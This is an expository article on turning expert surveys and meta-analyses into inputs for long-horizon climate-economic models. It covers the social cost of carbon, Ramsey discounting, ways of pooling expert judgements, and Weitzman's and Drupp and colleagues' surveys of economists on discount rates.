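# Expert surveys and meta-analyses as inputs to long-horizon economic models

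## How stated views become inputs to a model

Long-horizon economic models are computer models that project an economy over many decades or centuries, usually to estimate the present value of something with delayed consequences. Climate policy is a leading use. Some of the carbon dioxide that a power station emits this year will still be in the air in the 2200s, so an estimate of the harm depends on how rich people will be by then, what a degree of warming will cost them and how much weight we should give that cost today. No data set contains these numbers, so modellers get them from researchers who study the subject, either by asking them or by collecting their published work. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgements about an uncertain quantity, usually as probabilities or percentiles. A meta-analysis statistically summarises many published estimates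 of the same quantity.

The social cost of carbon (SCC) shows how such numbers enter a calculation. It is the present value of all future damage from emitting one more tonne. Analysts quote it per tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) or per tonne of carbon. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO2, so the second figure is 3.67 times the first. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to use the SCC regularly in its regulatory analyses after a federal appeals court sent back a fuel-economy rule in 2008 because the Department of Transportation had put no value on cutting emissions. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) gives a central figure of $190 per tonne of CO2 emitted in 2020, or about $700 per tonne of carbon.

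### Two runs and a difference

An integrated assessment model combines the economy and the climate to value emissions or policies. To calculate the SCC, modellers run it twice. In the baseline run, the model projects population, income and emissions, a climate module converts the emissions into temperatures, and a damage function converts the temperatures into a loss of output or welfare. The second run adds a pulse of emissions in one year, which raises temperatures very slightly in later years and changes the damages. For each year, the modellers subtract the baseline damages from the pulse damages, divide by the number of tonnes in the pulse, and discount the result back to the year of emission. The SCC is the sum of these yearly values. EPA carried both runs to 2300. In its results, the discounted yearly difference peaks before 2100 and then declines, because discounting eventually shrinks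 later damages faster than warming and growth enlarge them.

Historical data can supply only some of the inputs a long-horizon model needs. Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021), in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, built the income projections that EPA later adopted, starting from a statistical model by Müller, Stock and Watson. That model was estimated on 118 years of data from 113 countries, from 1900 to 2017, and the projections ran 283 years further, to 2300. In the extreme tails, incomes grew by an average of more than 5% a year, or shrank by more than 1% a year, over the whole projection. Growth of 5% a year for 280 years multiplies income more than 800,000 times. No country in the long historical series that Rennert and colleagues checked had averaged even 3% over a century, and they attributed the extreme paths to the model's distributional assumptions rather than the data. Emissions are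 even harder to project because they depend on policies and technologies with no historical counterpart. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, points out that modellers take the parameters of DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used integrated assessment model, from history or from scenarios, and that the future may fall outside both.

Modellers therefore turn to experts, though experts may not always be able to help. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe the ideal target for expert judgement as something measurable in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. They also relay a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. This warning applies to income and emissions in 2200, which depend almost entirely on behaviour.

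### The discount rate

The social discount rate is the annual rate at which a public decision marks down future benefits and costs. The Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey's work of 1928 on saving, breaks it into parts:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, discounts future wellbeing only because it comes later. If ρ is zero, a person in 2200 counts as much as a person now. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. With η = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and with η = 2, a quarter as much. Some sources, including Cai, use the inverse of η, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution.

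EPA's central case has ρ = 0.20% and η = 1.24. If consumption grows by 1.5% a year, the discount rate is 0.20 + 1.24 × 1.5 = 2.06%, and $100 of damage a century away has a present value of about $13. If growth is only 0.5%, the rate drops to 0.82% and the present value rises to about $44. Growth affects the SCC in at least two ways. It raises the damage, because richer people have more to lose from warming, and it lowers the weight on each lost dollar, because richer people feel the loss less.

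We will eventually be able to observe g, but never ρ, which is at least partly an ethical choice. EPA chose ρ and η so that the resulting discount rates would match evidence from government bond yields, rather than asking anyone for a value of ρ. It cited surveys of economists as agreeing with its central rate. With discount rates averaging 2.5%, 2.0% and 1.5% over the first decade, its estimates of the SCC for 2020 emissions were $120, $190 and $340 per tonne of CO2, respectively. Lowering the rate by one percentage point nearly triples the SCC, which explains why so many surveys have focused on the discount rate.

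### Monte Carlo simulation

If every input has a single value, the two runs give a single SCC. To account for uncertainty in the inputs, modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws one value for each uncertain input from that input's probability distribution, runs the model twice, stores the resulting SCC and repeats with fresh draws. EPA collected 10,000 results for each of the nine combinations of its three damage functions and three near-term discount rates. The stored results form a distribution whose mean is the SCC. These distributions have long right tails, so a few very damaging draws pull the mean up.

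Running a model more times reduces the sampling noise in the mean, which shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, but it does not correct a mistaken input distribution or a mistaken assumption about which inputs move together. In the procedure of Rennert and colleagues, each draw first selects a growth path and then takes fossil-fuel emissions from the experts' answers for that level of income. The draw keeps the same percentile from 2025 to 2300, so a world that starts high in the experts' range of emissions stays high in it. Fixing the percentile was a choice, and a different choice would have given a different spread.

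Rennert and colleagues also tested how much such links can matter. They first applied the Ramsey rule inside each draw, so that a fast-growing world discounts at a higher rate. With a near-term rate of 2%, the mean SCC was $171 per tonne of CO2. When they instead used a constant 2% in every draw, the mean rose to $785. Their damage function, taken from DICE, makes damage a percentage of output, so the richest futures lose the most dollars, and a constant rate gives those dollars the same weight as dollars lost in poorer futures. Dropping the top and bottom 1% of income paths cut the constant-rate mean from $785 to $371 but changed the Ramsey mean by less than half a percent. The far tail of the growth distribution, about which little is known, can thus dominate the result or barely affect it, depending on whether the discount rate is assumed to vary with growth.

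### From an answer to a curve

Monte Carlo simulation needs a complete distribution for each uncertain input, but surveys collect only a single best estimate or a few percentiles. Suppose an economist estimates in a survey what share of output the world would lose each year at 3°C of warming. She gives a 10th percentile of 1%, a median of 2% and a 90th percentile of 4%. This means she sees a one in ten chance that the loss is below 1%, even odds that it is above or below 2%, and a one in ten chance that it is above 4%.

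The analyst now fits a curve to the economist's three answers. They are not symmetrical about the median, so a normal curve cannot fit them. A lognormal curve fits exactly because each answer is double the one before. In a normal curve the 90th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so the logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of ln 2 / 1.28 = 0.54. The mean loss is then 2.3% and the 99th percentile 7.0%. Another analyst might join two half-normal curves at the median and stretch each to match its outer percentile. That curve also fits all three answers, but its 99th percentile is 5.6%. The economist's answers give no basis for choosing between the two curves, yet the SCC is sensitive to the upper tail, where they differ.

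Asking experts for more percentiles leaves the analyst less freedom in choosing a distribution. Rennert and colleagues asked ten growth economists for the 1st, 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles of future income per head in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They fitted each expert's answers with a Johnson SU curve, which can be skewed and have heavy tails. They asked a separate panel on emissions for a minimum and a maximum as well, and joined the points on the cumulative curve with straight lines, so they didn't have to assume a tail beyond the range each expert gave.

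A histogram of fifty experts' best estimates shows only between-expert disagreement, the spread of their central estimates around one another. It omits within-expert uncertainty, the spread of each expert's own distribution, so it does not represent the full uncertainty about the quantity, though modelers may be tempted to use it that way. If fifty economists all estimate a loss of 2%, the histogram has no width, even if each of them believes the loss could be anything from zero to 10%.

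### From a literature to a curve

In a meta-analysis, the analyst gathers published estimates of a quantity, decides which studies to include and adjusts the estimates to a common basis. The analyst can then either run a regression, whose coefficients and standard errors define a distribution, or treat the collected estimates themselves as the distribution.

The choice of which estimates to include in a meta-analysis can greatly affect the result. In 2009 a working group of US agencies based its first interim SCC values on a meta-analysis by the economist Richard Tol. According to EPA, the group kept only estimates from peer-reviewed studies that weighted a dollar of damage equally in every country, assumed business as usual and came from the latest published version of three particular models. EPA's 2023 report used a meta-analysis, by Howard and Sterner, only for one of its three damage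 functions. That function gave an SCC of $200 per tonne of CO2 for 2020, while the other two, built up sector by sector, each gave $190. The close agreement is somewhat reassuring, although all three estimates use the same growth, emissions and discounting assumptions.

The spread of a set of estimates is easily confused with the uncertainty about their mean. Suppose 25 studies of the loss at 3°C have a mean of 4% of output and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the studies' errors are independent, the standard error of the mean is 3/√25 = 0.6 points. A normal distribution centered on 4% gives a loss above 8% a probability of about 9% if its standard deviation is 3 points, but practically zero if it is 0.6 points.

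The right width depends on why the studies differ. If all 25 estimate the same quantity with independent measurement errors, averaging cancels most of the error and the right width is 0.6. If they differ because they rest on rival assumptions, of which at most one can be true, averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty and the wide curve is closer to correct. Real literatures fall between these two cases because authors borrow data and methods from one another. Suppose each study's error has a standard deviation of 3 points and the errors of any two studies have a correlation of 0.3. The standard error of the mean is then 1.7 points rather than 0.6, and a thousand more studies of the same kind would reduce it only to 1.6.

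The standard error of fifty economists' mean answer describes how precisely a survey has measured opinion among economists. Adding respondents can make that measurement more precise, but it cannot establish how well economists know the quantity they are estimating.

### Merging experts who disagree

A model usually takes one probability distribution per input, but a panel of ten experts supplies ten. Two rules for merging them are common. The linear pool averages the probabilities that the experts give to each range of outcomes. Quantile averaging takes the mean of the experts' 10th percentiles, the mean of their medians, and so on for the other percentiles. Either rule can weight the experts equally or by how well they assessed test questions whose answers the analyst knows, which is called performance weighting.

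Take two experts on average annual growth in income per head over the next 75 years. The first gives a normal curve with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points; the second gives one with a mean of 3% and the same standard deviation. Both rules put mean growth at 2%, as they always agree on the mean of the quantity they merge, a property that *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, sets out. They disagree about the spread. With equal weights the variance of the pool has two components:

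variance of the pool = average of the experts' variances + variance of their means = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25

The 0.25 is the variance from each expert's own uncertainty, and the 1 is the variance from disagreement between experts. Together they make 1.25, which gives a standard deviation of 1.12 points. Quantile averaging instead gives a normal curve centred on 2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) describes the rule as shape-preserving for families such as the normal. Here it also preserves the experts' confidence, so the spread of the combined forecast leaves out their disagreement.

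| | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Mean growth per year | 2% | 2% |
| Standard deviation | 1.12 points | 0.5 points |
| 10th to 90th percentile | 0.6% to 3.4% | 1.4% to 2.6% |
| Probability of growth between 1.5% and 2.5% | 16% | 68% |
| Expected income after 75 years, as a multiple of today's | 6.2 | 4.8 |

Quantile averaging gives its most awkward result in the fourth row. Each of the two experts gives growth between 1.5% and 2.5% a probability of 16%, but the merged curve gives it 68%.

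The last row shows how the choice of averaging method affects the model. With continuous compounding, growth at a rate g for 75 years multiplies income by e^(75g). The expected multiple is 2.3 under the first expert's curve and 10.2 under the second's, and the pool averages the two to 6.2. The quantile average of the same two curves gives 4.8, almost a quarter less. The gap comes from compounding. An extra point of growth adds more to final income than a missing point takes away, so a wider distribution has a higher mean. Unlike the pool, the quantile average also depends on the units. If the analyst averages the experts' percentiles for income instead of growth, the expected multiple rises to 6.2, matching the pool, and the median rises from 4.5 to 5.8.

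Quantile averaging still has serious defenders. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, compared it with probability averaging (the pool) on forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running US survey. The quantile average did better both where the pool was overconfident and where it was underconfident. In theory, the pool is also too wide when every expert is well calibrated, meaning that true values fall within the stated ranges as often as the expert claims. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) makes the same criticism, adds that quantile averages can be too narrow when the individual forecasts are, and proposes a rule between the two.

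Most experts are not well calibrated. Colson and Cooke examined 33 elicitation studies in which experts had also answered test questions from their own fields. For 233 of 320 experts, a standard 5% significance test rejected the hypothesis that their stated probabilities were accurate. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, applied the test to the experts' combined distributions in 49 studies. It rejected the quantile average in 28 of them and the equally weighted pool in 2. Cooke originated the main performance-weighting method and so has a stake in the wider argument, but this comparison is between two alternatives to that method.

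Cooke's evidence seems more relevant for inputs that run to 2100 or 2300. Forecasters of next year's inflation soon learn whether their ranges were too narrow, but nobody has had that feedback on a forecast for 2200, and people are unlikely to be better calibrated without it. Rennert and colleagues averaged their experts' probabilities rather than their percentiles. The combined range may be somewhat too wide as a result, but that seems a smaller fault than discarding the experts' disagreement.

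### Reweighting results that already exist

Sometimes the model runs exist already, or the published estimates do, and only the view about their inputs has changed. Reweighting gives the existing results new probabilities so that their inputs match the different view. Each result receives

weight = new probability / old probability

and every average then uses these weights. Suppose four equally likely runs have produced SCCs of $10, $20, $40 and $80, with a mean of $37.50. An expert looks at the assumptions behind the runs and gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each old probability was 0.25, so the weights are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, and the new mean is $26. For a continuous input such as growth, the heights of the two probability curves take the place of the probabilities.

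The price is precision, because the average now leans on fewer runs. A common measure of the loss is

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

In the example, the effective sample is 4² / 4.8 = 3.3, so the new mean is roughly as noisy as a plain average of 3.3 runs. This loss is mild, but it grows quickly as the expert's distribution moves away from the model's. Suppose a model has 10,000 runs with normally distributed growth rates, and the expert's distribution has the same width but a different centre. If the centres are one standard deviation apart, the effective sample is about 3,700 runs. At two standard deviations it is about 180, and at three it is about one.

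Reweighting cannot account for outcomes that none of the existing runs produced. Whatever probabilities the expert chooses, the mean of the four runs stays between $10 and $80. If she sees a one in twenty chance of an SCC of $500, the formula would require dividing by that outcome's old probability, which is zero, so someone has to run the model again. A set of runs can also miss combinations of inputs. It may cover every plausible growth rate and every plausible response of the climate to CO2 but include no run in which both are high.

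Rennert and colleagues could reweight the statistical model's runs because their experts' combined range was narrower than the model's. They removed the most extreme of its 2,000 growth paths, then shifted probability among the rest until average OECD income matched target percentiles, which moved from the model's in 2030 to the experts' by 2200. This kept the model's country-by-country detail, which no panel could have supplied in a two-hour interview. If the experts' range had been the wider one, the paths would not have included the more extreme futures they had in mind. Reweighting also cannot correct an omission that all the runs share. EPA says its estimates leave out, among other things, biodiversity loss and most of the damage from extreme weather, and any reweighted average of its 10,000 draws would leave them out too.

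## Weitzman's survey of 2,160 economists on the discount rate

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, asked economists with PhDs what rate should be used to discount the effects of climate policy. In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), he turned 2,160 replies into a schedule of rates that starts at about 4% and falls towards zero over three centuries. Each respondent named one constant rate, so the schedule falls only because their rates differed.

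### The question and the answers

Weitzman emailed the economists to ask "what real interest rate do you think should be used", considering everything relevant, to discount the expected benefits and costs of projects to counter climate change. A real rate excludes inflation. Freeman and Groom (2015), in *Positively gamma discounting*, note that he also invited a "gut feeling" and a "back-of-the-envelope guesstimate".

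Replies came from 48 countries and ranged from −3% to 27%. According to *The Rate of Discount for Public Investments*, a chapter of a public finance textbook, most were between 1% and 6%, the most common was 2%, and three were negative. Many economists were reluctant to name one rate, probably because they knew that the right rate depends on the model, but most did when Weitzman persisted. Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng, who later ran their own survey, report that his replies had a mean of 3.96% and a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. Weitzman also surveyed a smaller panel of leading economists, whose answers had a similar mean and spread.

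Each economist gave one number without a range, so the standard deviation measures only disagreement between the economists. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, also call the respondents a convenience sample, meaning that Weitzman did not draw them at random. The mean describes the economists who replied but may not represent the profession.

### Averaging discount factors

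The discount factor is the present value of one dollar received in year t. With a constant rate r and continuous compounding, it is e^(−rt). A dollar due in a century is worth 36.8 cents today at 1% and 0.1 cents at 7%. Averaging the two rates gives 4% and a value of 1.8 cents, while averaging the two discount factors gives 18.4 cents, ten times as much.

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, had already argued for averaging discount factors rather than rates. He assumed that one rate will prove right but that nobody yet knows which, because future returns on capital depend on technology and other things we cannot foresee. If 1% and 7% are equally likely, a dollar received in 100 years is worth 36.8 cents today at the first rate and 0.1 cents at the second, so its expected value is 18.4 cents. Discounting at the average rate of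 4% gives only 1.8 cents, which is not its value at either of the possible rates.

Cropper, Freeman and colleagues calculate in *Declining Discount Rates* that a constant rate of 1.69% over the whole century would also give 18.4 cents. By year 100, though, the average discount factor is shrinking by only 1.01% a year. Weitzman's schedule lists yearly rates like the 1.01%, not averages from the start to a given year like the 1.69%.

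To apply the method to his survey, Weitzman treated each economist's answer x as one possible true rate, with a probability of 1 in 2,160. This is a linear pool in which every expert's distribution is a single point. The average discount factor is

A(t) = average of e^(−xt) over all the answers

Weitzman noticed that the answers roughly followed a gamma distribution, a curve over positive numbers with a long right tail. For a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, its height at rate x is proportional to x^(a−1) e^(−bx), where a = μ²/σ² and b = μ/σ². Discounting multiplies each height by e^(−xt), which merely turns b into b + t. The average factor therefore has a simple form:

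A(t) = (b / (b + t))^a = (1 + tσ²/μ)^(−μ²/σ²)

The effective rate in year t is the proportional speed at which this factor falls:

R(t) = −A′(t) / A(t) = a / (b + t) = μ / (1 + tσ²/μ)

At t = 0 the effective rate equals the mean answer, and it would stay there if all the economists had agreed, because σ would be zero. With Weitzman's figures, σ²/μ is 0.0294² / 0.0396 = 0.0218. At year 100 the denominator, 1 + tσ²/μ, is 1 + 2.18 = 3.18, and the rate is 3.96 / 3.18 = 1.24%. The average discount factor is then 0.122, compared with 0.019 at a constant rate of 3.96%.

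| Year | Effective rate | Present value of $1,000 | Present value at a constant 3.96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.96% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 25 | 2.56% | $454 | $372 |
| 50 | 1.89% | $262 | $138 |
| 100 | 1.24% | $122 | $19 |
| 200 | 0.74% | $47 | $0.36 |
| 300 | 0.52% | $26 | $0.01 |

For practical use, Weitzman rounded the curve to steps: 4% for the first five years, 3% up to year 25, 2% up to year 75, 1% up to year 300, and zero after that.

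### Why the lowest rates dominate

Over short horizons, all answers count about equally in the average discount factor. As the horizon lengthens, the discount factors of economists who chose high rates shrink to almost nothing, leaving those of the low-rate economists to determine the average. Dong and colleagues describe the very long run as a "dictatorship of the patient". On the fitted gamma curve, about 11% of economists chose a rate below 1%. Their discount factors make up 49% of the average at year 100, while those of the 40% who chose a rate above the mean make up less than 2%.

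The schedule's rates for the most distant years therefore depend on a few very low answers and on how the analyst handles them. A gamma distribution excludes negative rates. If Weitzman had averaged the raw answers, a single answer of −3% would have produced a discount factor of e^6, or 403, at year 200. Divided among 2,160 respondents, that would have added 0.19 to an average of about 0.05, and the effective rate would have been negative.

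The choice of fit also matters at ordinary rates. Freeman and Groom fitted a gamma curve to the positive answers by maximum likelihood, which selects the curve that makes the observed answers most probable. Their curve is narrower than Weitzman's, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, and implies a rate of 1.56% at year 100 instead of 1.24%.

Even where the rate is simply unknown, present values may not be the right thing to average. A dollar invested for a century grows to $2.72 at 1% and to $1,097 at 7%. The average of these is $550, which corresponds to a constant rate of 6.3%. Averaging the discount factors gave 1.69% from the same beliefs. Economists call this discrepancy the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle, after Weitzman and the French economist Christian Gollier. Arrow, Cropper and colleagues (2012) write in *How Should Benefits and Costs Be Discounted in an Intergenerational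 Context?* that averaging discount factors is consistent with maximising utility if utility is logarithmic (η = 1). Szekeres, in *Correcting the Error in Gamma Discounting*, rejects Weitzman's definition of expected present value.

The uncertainty also has to persist for the effective rate to decline. If the true rate varied independently from year to year, high and low years would offset one another within each possible future.

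### A recommendation or a forecast

Weitzman's 1998 argument concerned an unknown fact, but his survey question was ambiguous. An economist could read it as asking what we owe to later generations or what safe investments will earn. The words "interest rate" suggest a forecast, while the mention of climate change may have prompted ethical answers. Freeman and Groom base their objection on this ambiguity. They show that each reading calls for a different way of pooling the answers, but they do not say which reading is correct.

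Suppose the economists were forecasting the average yield on government bonds over the next century. At the end of the century everyone will know the true figure and agree on whose forecast was closest. Until then, averaging the forecasts cancels part of their errors, so the relevant spread is the standard error of the mean, σ/√N, where N is the number of independent forecasts. Putting σ²/N in place of σ² in the gamma formula gives a close approximation to Freeman and Groom's more elaborate method:

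R(t) = μ / (1 + tσ²/(Nμ))

With 2,160 independent forecasts the rate at year 100 is still 3.96%, and the schedule is flat.

Now suppose the answers were ethical judgements. Nothing that happens in the next century would show which economist was right. Surveying more economists would not reduce the disagreement, so the standard deviation remains the relevant measure of spread. The rate at year 100 is then 1.24%, as Weitzman found.

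Forecasters' errors are correlated, like those of published studies, so 2,160 forecasts contain only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones. The survey gives no way to estimate that number. Freeman and Groom tried values of N from 1,000 down to 12, and at 12 the formula above gives a rate of 3.35% at year 100. Even 12 may be too high. If the correlation were 0.3, an unlimited number of forecasts would contain only as much information as 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent ones, and the rate at year 100 would be about 2.4%. The two readings therefore differ sharply only if the forecasters' errors are mostly independent, which seems doubtful because forecasters read the same journals.

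Freeman and Groom then valued the damage from one tonne of carbon both ways. In 2000 dollars, gamma discounting gave an SCC of $15.93 per tonne of carbon, about three times the $5.35 from the forecast reading with N = 12. A constant 4% rate gave $5.71, so pooling the answers as forecasts produced almost the same SCC as a constant 4%. Per tonne of CO2, the gamma and forecast figures are $4.34 and $1.46, both far below EPA's $190, which rests on newer damage estimates and lower discount rates.

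The choice matters more the later the costs fall due. For decommissioning Britain's closed nuclear power stations, gamma discounting gave a present value only 20% above the forecast reading. When Freeman and Groom delayed the same costs by 50 years, the gap grew to 175%. The climate model also matters. Compared with a constant rate at the mean, gamma discounting raised Freeman and Groom's SCC by about 180%, but Dong and colleagues, also using Weitzman's data, found an increase of only 70%. Part of the difference is probably because people in Dong and colleagues' model become less vulnerable to warming as they grow richer, which leaves less damage in the distant years when the low rates apply.

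Weitzman thought most of the disagreement was ethical. According to Arrow and colleagues, he called differences over the future of the economy the "tip of the iceberg" compared with differences over justice between generations. But even an ethical answer usually includes a forecast, because an economist with settled views on ρ and η still has to predict consumption growth to choose a rate. Freeman and Groom recommend pooling that part of the answer as a forecast, which again flattens the schedule. Weitzman's data cannot separate the ethical judgments from the forecasts, because he didn't ask for reasons. Drupp, Freeman and Groom (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, later asked economists about each component of the rate separately.

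### Discounting under ethical disagreement

Weitzman's original justification fails if the survey answers are ethical judgements, because he weighted each rate by the probability that it is the true one, and an ethical position has no such probability. Averaging discount factors then needs an argument from collective choice.

Heal and Millner (2014), in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, supply one. They treat the pure rate of time preference, ρ, as a matter on which reasonable people can differ, much as they differ over the death penalty. A planner divides each year's consumption among people with different values of ρ, giving each person's wellbeing equal weight at the start. The planner aims for an efficient division, in which no one can gain without someone else losing. The impatient receive larger shares early on, and the patient receive larger shares later. After a century or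 two most consumption goes to patient people, so the group discounts extra consumption at close to their rate. The group's discount factor for wellbeing is

group factor = [average of e^(−ρt/η)]^η

With η = 1, this is the plain average of the individual discount factors, as in Weitzman's method. With a larger η, the group's rate declines more slowly, and as η grows without limit, it approaches the average of the individual rates. Heal and Millner used ρ = 0.1%, from Nicholas Stern, who led a UK government review of climate economics, and ρ = 1.5%, from Nordhaus. With equal weights, the group's rate starts at 0.8% and falls by year 100 to 0.38% if η = 1 or 0.56% if η = 2. In both cases it eventually approaches Stern's 0.1%. For every η Heal and Millner tried, from 1 to 3, the SCC lay between the values for Stern's rate and Nordhaus's.

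Heal and Millner's formula supports a declining rate for a group that disagrees about ρ, but it gives limited support to gamma discounting. The formula assumes that everyone agrees on growth and η, whereas Weitzman asked for the whole interest rate, which also reflects views on both. The formula also depends on patient people receiving more consumption later. The economists Weitzman surveyed will not be alive in 2200, so the consumption will go to people who took no part in the bargain, and the trade that makes the arrangement efficient will never take place.

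Freeman and Groom describe another derivation, which replaces the planner with an imaginary market among the experts. It yields Weitzman's formula if utility is logarithmic and each expert's wealth is inversely proportional to her ρ. An economist with a ρ of 1% would need four times the wealth of one with a ρ of 4%.

Other fair procedures give a discount rate that doesn't decline. If the economists voted by majority on a constant rate, the median answer would win. The median of Weitzman's fitted curve is about 3.3%, which makes a dollar in a century worth about 4 cents today rather than 12.

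A declining schedule can also produce plans that later decision-makers reverse. For example, a project that costs $100 in year 100 and returns $102 a year later is worth doing when judged today, at an effective rate of 1.24%. If officials in year 100 restart the same schedule at 3.96%, they will cancel the project. Arrow and colleagues see no inconsistency where the decline comes from uncertainty about the economy, because officials who change course will have learned something in the meantime. If the decline comes from a fixed ethical disagreement, the reversal is predictable from the start because officials will have nothing new to learn.

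Arrow and colleagues wrote their paper after EPA asked twelve economists in 2011 how to discount costs and benefits across generations. All twelve agreed that disagreement over preferences should not be the basis for a declining schedule of discount rates. The panel included Weitzman and Geoffrey Heal, who soon afterwards developed the efficiency argument with Antony Millner. If Weitzman was right that his survey respondents disagreed mostly about ethics, the panel's position rules out basing a declining schedule on their answers, as he had done.

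### Governments that adopted declining rates

Several governments adopted declining rates but derived them from uncertainty about interest rates or growth. The UK has used a declining schedule since 2003. Its starting rate of 3.5% comes from the Ramsey rule, with 1.5% for time preference and the risk of catastrophe, η = 1 and growth of 2%. The rate falls in steps, to 3% after 30 years and eventually to 1% after 300. The steps follow OXERA's *A Social Time Preference Rate for Use in Long-Term Discounting* (2002), a consultancy report for three UK government departments. OXERA took the pace of the decline from a model of US interest rates by Richard Newell and William Pizer, who simulated 100,000 future paths and averaged the discount factors. In an appendix, OXERA described Weitzman's survey as "an entertaining experiment".

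France chose a rate of 4% for the first 30 years and 2% after that, a compromise that Cropper and colleagues loosely relate to uncertainty about long-run growth. By 2014, Norway and Denmark had also adopted declining rates, and the Netherlands and Sweden were considering them.

Newell, Pizer and Prest's *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon* derives the decline in the discount rate from a probability distribution of future economic growth. Each growth path has its own Ramsey rate, and averaging the discount factors across paths gives slow-growth paths the most weight in the far future. EPA's 2023 estimates use this method with the same ρ and η on every path, so their low discount rates in later centuries come from projections of slow growth.

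## Later surveys on discounting: economists, philosophers and the public

In 2014 Drupp and colleagues surveyed economists who had published on discounting, asking them for a value for each term of the Ramsey rule and, separately, for the discount rate they would recommend. Researchers have since surveyed philosophers and a wider range of economists, and estimated ρ and η for members of the public in 76 countries. Economists and philosophers recommend similar rates, a little above 2% on average, but they disagree about ρ and η, which integrated assessment models use directly.

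### The specialists' answers

Drupp and colleagues defined potential experts as anyone who had written or co-written a relevant article since 2000 in one of 103 leading economics journals. This gave 627 names, including some co-authors who knew little about discounting. Of the people on this list, 185 (30%) supplied numbers and another 12 sent only comments.

Europeans were more likely to reply than others, and they recommended lower rates, 1.91% on average against 2.60%. Weighting Europeans by their share of the original 627 economists, about 37%, would raise the mean recommended rate only slightly, from 2.27% to about 2.34%. Drupp and colleagues also followed up with 60 randomly chosen economists who had not replied. Thirteen of them eventually recommended a rate, averaging 2.02%, which gives little sign that the majority who did not reply held very different views.

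The survey asked respondents to advise an imaginary international organisation on public projects with effects lasting more than a century. They forecast global growth and the risk-free interest rate, recommended values for ρ and η, and then named the discount rate the organisation should use. The questionnaire did not mention the Ramsey rule, to avoid prompting respondents to make their answers consistent with it.

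| | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Most common | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | 1.70% | 0.91 | 1.6% | 2% | −2% to 5% |
| Pure rate of time preference (ρ) | 1.10% | 1.47 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 1.35 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2.38% | 1.32 | 2% | 2% | 0% to 6% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2.27% | 1.62 | 2% | 2% | 0% to 10% |
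| Rate implied by the respondent's own ρ, η and g | 3.48% | 3.52 | 3% | 4% | −2% to 26% |

Only 38% of respondents gave a value of 0.1% or less, although the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reported a broad consensus that ρ should be zero or close to it. A modeller who wants a single ρ from this survey could defend the most common answer, the median or the mean, and the choice matters. All else equal, a ρ of 0.5% cuts the weight on damage a century away by 39%, and a ρ of 1.1% by 67%.

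If we ignore any correlation between these answers, the standard deviations in the table imply that ρ and η each account for about a third of the variance in the implied rates, and growth for about a quarter. This supports Weitzman's belief that economists disagree mostly about ethics, although some economists infer ρ and η from market behaviour and would not call them ethical choices. Respondents also said how much weight a government should give to justice towards future generations and how much to forecast returns on financial assets, and four-fifths gave some weight to both. A regression suggests that an economist who relied only on asset returns would recommend a rate two percentage points higher than one who relied only on justice.

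Drupp and colleagues emphasise how much respondents agree on the final rate. They asked for the lowest and highest rates each respondent would be comfortable recommending. 77% gave a range that included 2%, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. The second figure is weaker than it sounds, since it counts an economist whose range runs from 3% to 6%. Nordhaus's long-term rate of 4.5% fell within the ranges of 31% of respondents, and Stern's 1.4% within those of 58%.

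### Parts that do not add up

Only 36 respondents, about a fifth, recommended a rate equal to their own ρ + ηg. On average, ρ + ηg was 1.2 percentage points higher than the recommended rate. Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng (2022), in *The Discounting Premium Puzzle*, object that asking for the components nudged people towards the Ramsey rule, but even if it did, most respondents still recommended a rate that differed from the rule.

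Some respondents explained that they had lowered their rate because growth is uncertain. When annual growth varies randomly around a known average, a cautious planner saves more for the future, and the rule becomes

r = ρ + ηg − ½η(η + 1)σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of annual growth. With the mean η of 1.35 and a σ of 3.6%, a value from the literature, the last term lowers the rate by only 0.2 points. Drupp and colleagues calculated that the 97 respondents who recommended less than their parts implied would need an average σ of 11%. The formula assumes that good and bad years are independent, however, and doubt about growth over a whole century would justify a larger cut. Other respondents expected environmental goods to become scarcer and more valuable, and they recommended rates about one point lower than the rest. Those who went above their own parts often argued that public money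 should earn what it could earn elsewhere.

An integrated assessment model needs ρ and η because growth differs from year to year and from draw to draw. But combined with the respondents' own growth forecasts, their ρ and η give a discount rate 1.2 percentage points above the one they recommend, which makes damage a century away worth about 70% less. A modeller could lower ρ, η or both to match the recommended rate, but the survey answers don't show which to lower. Anyone who uses these answers to revise published estimates of the SCC faces the same problem.

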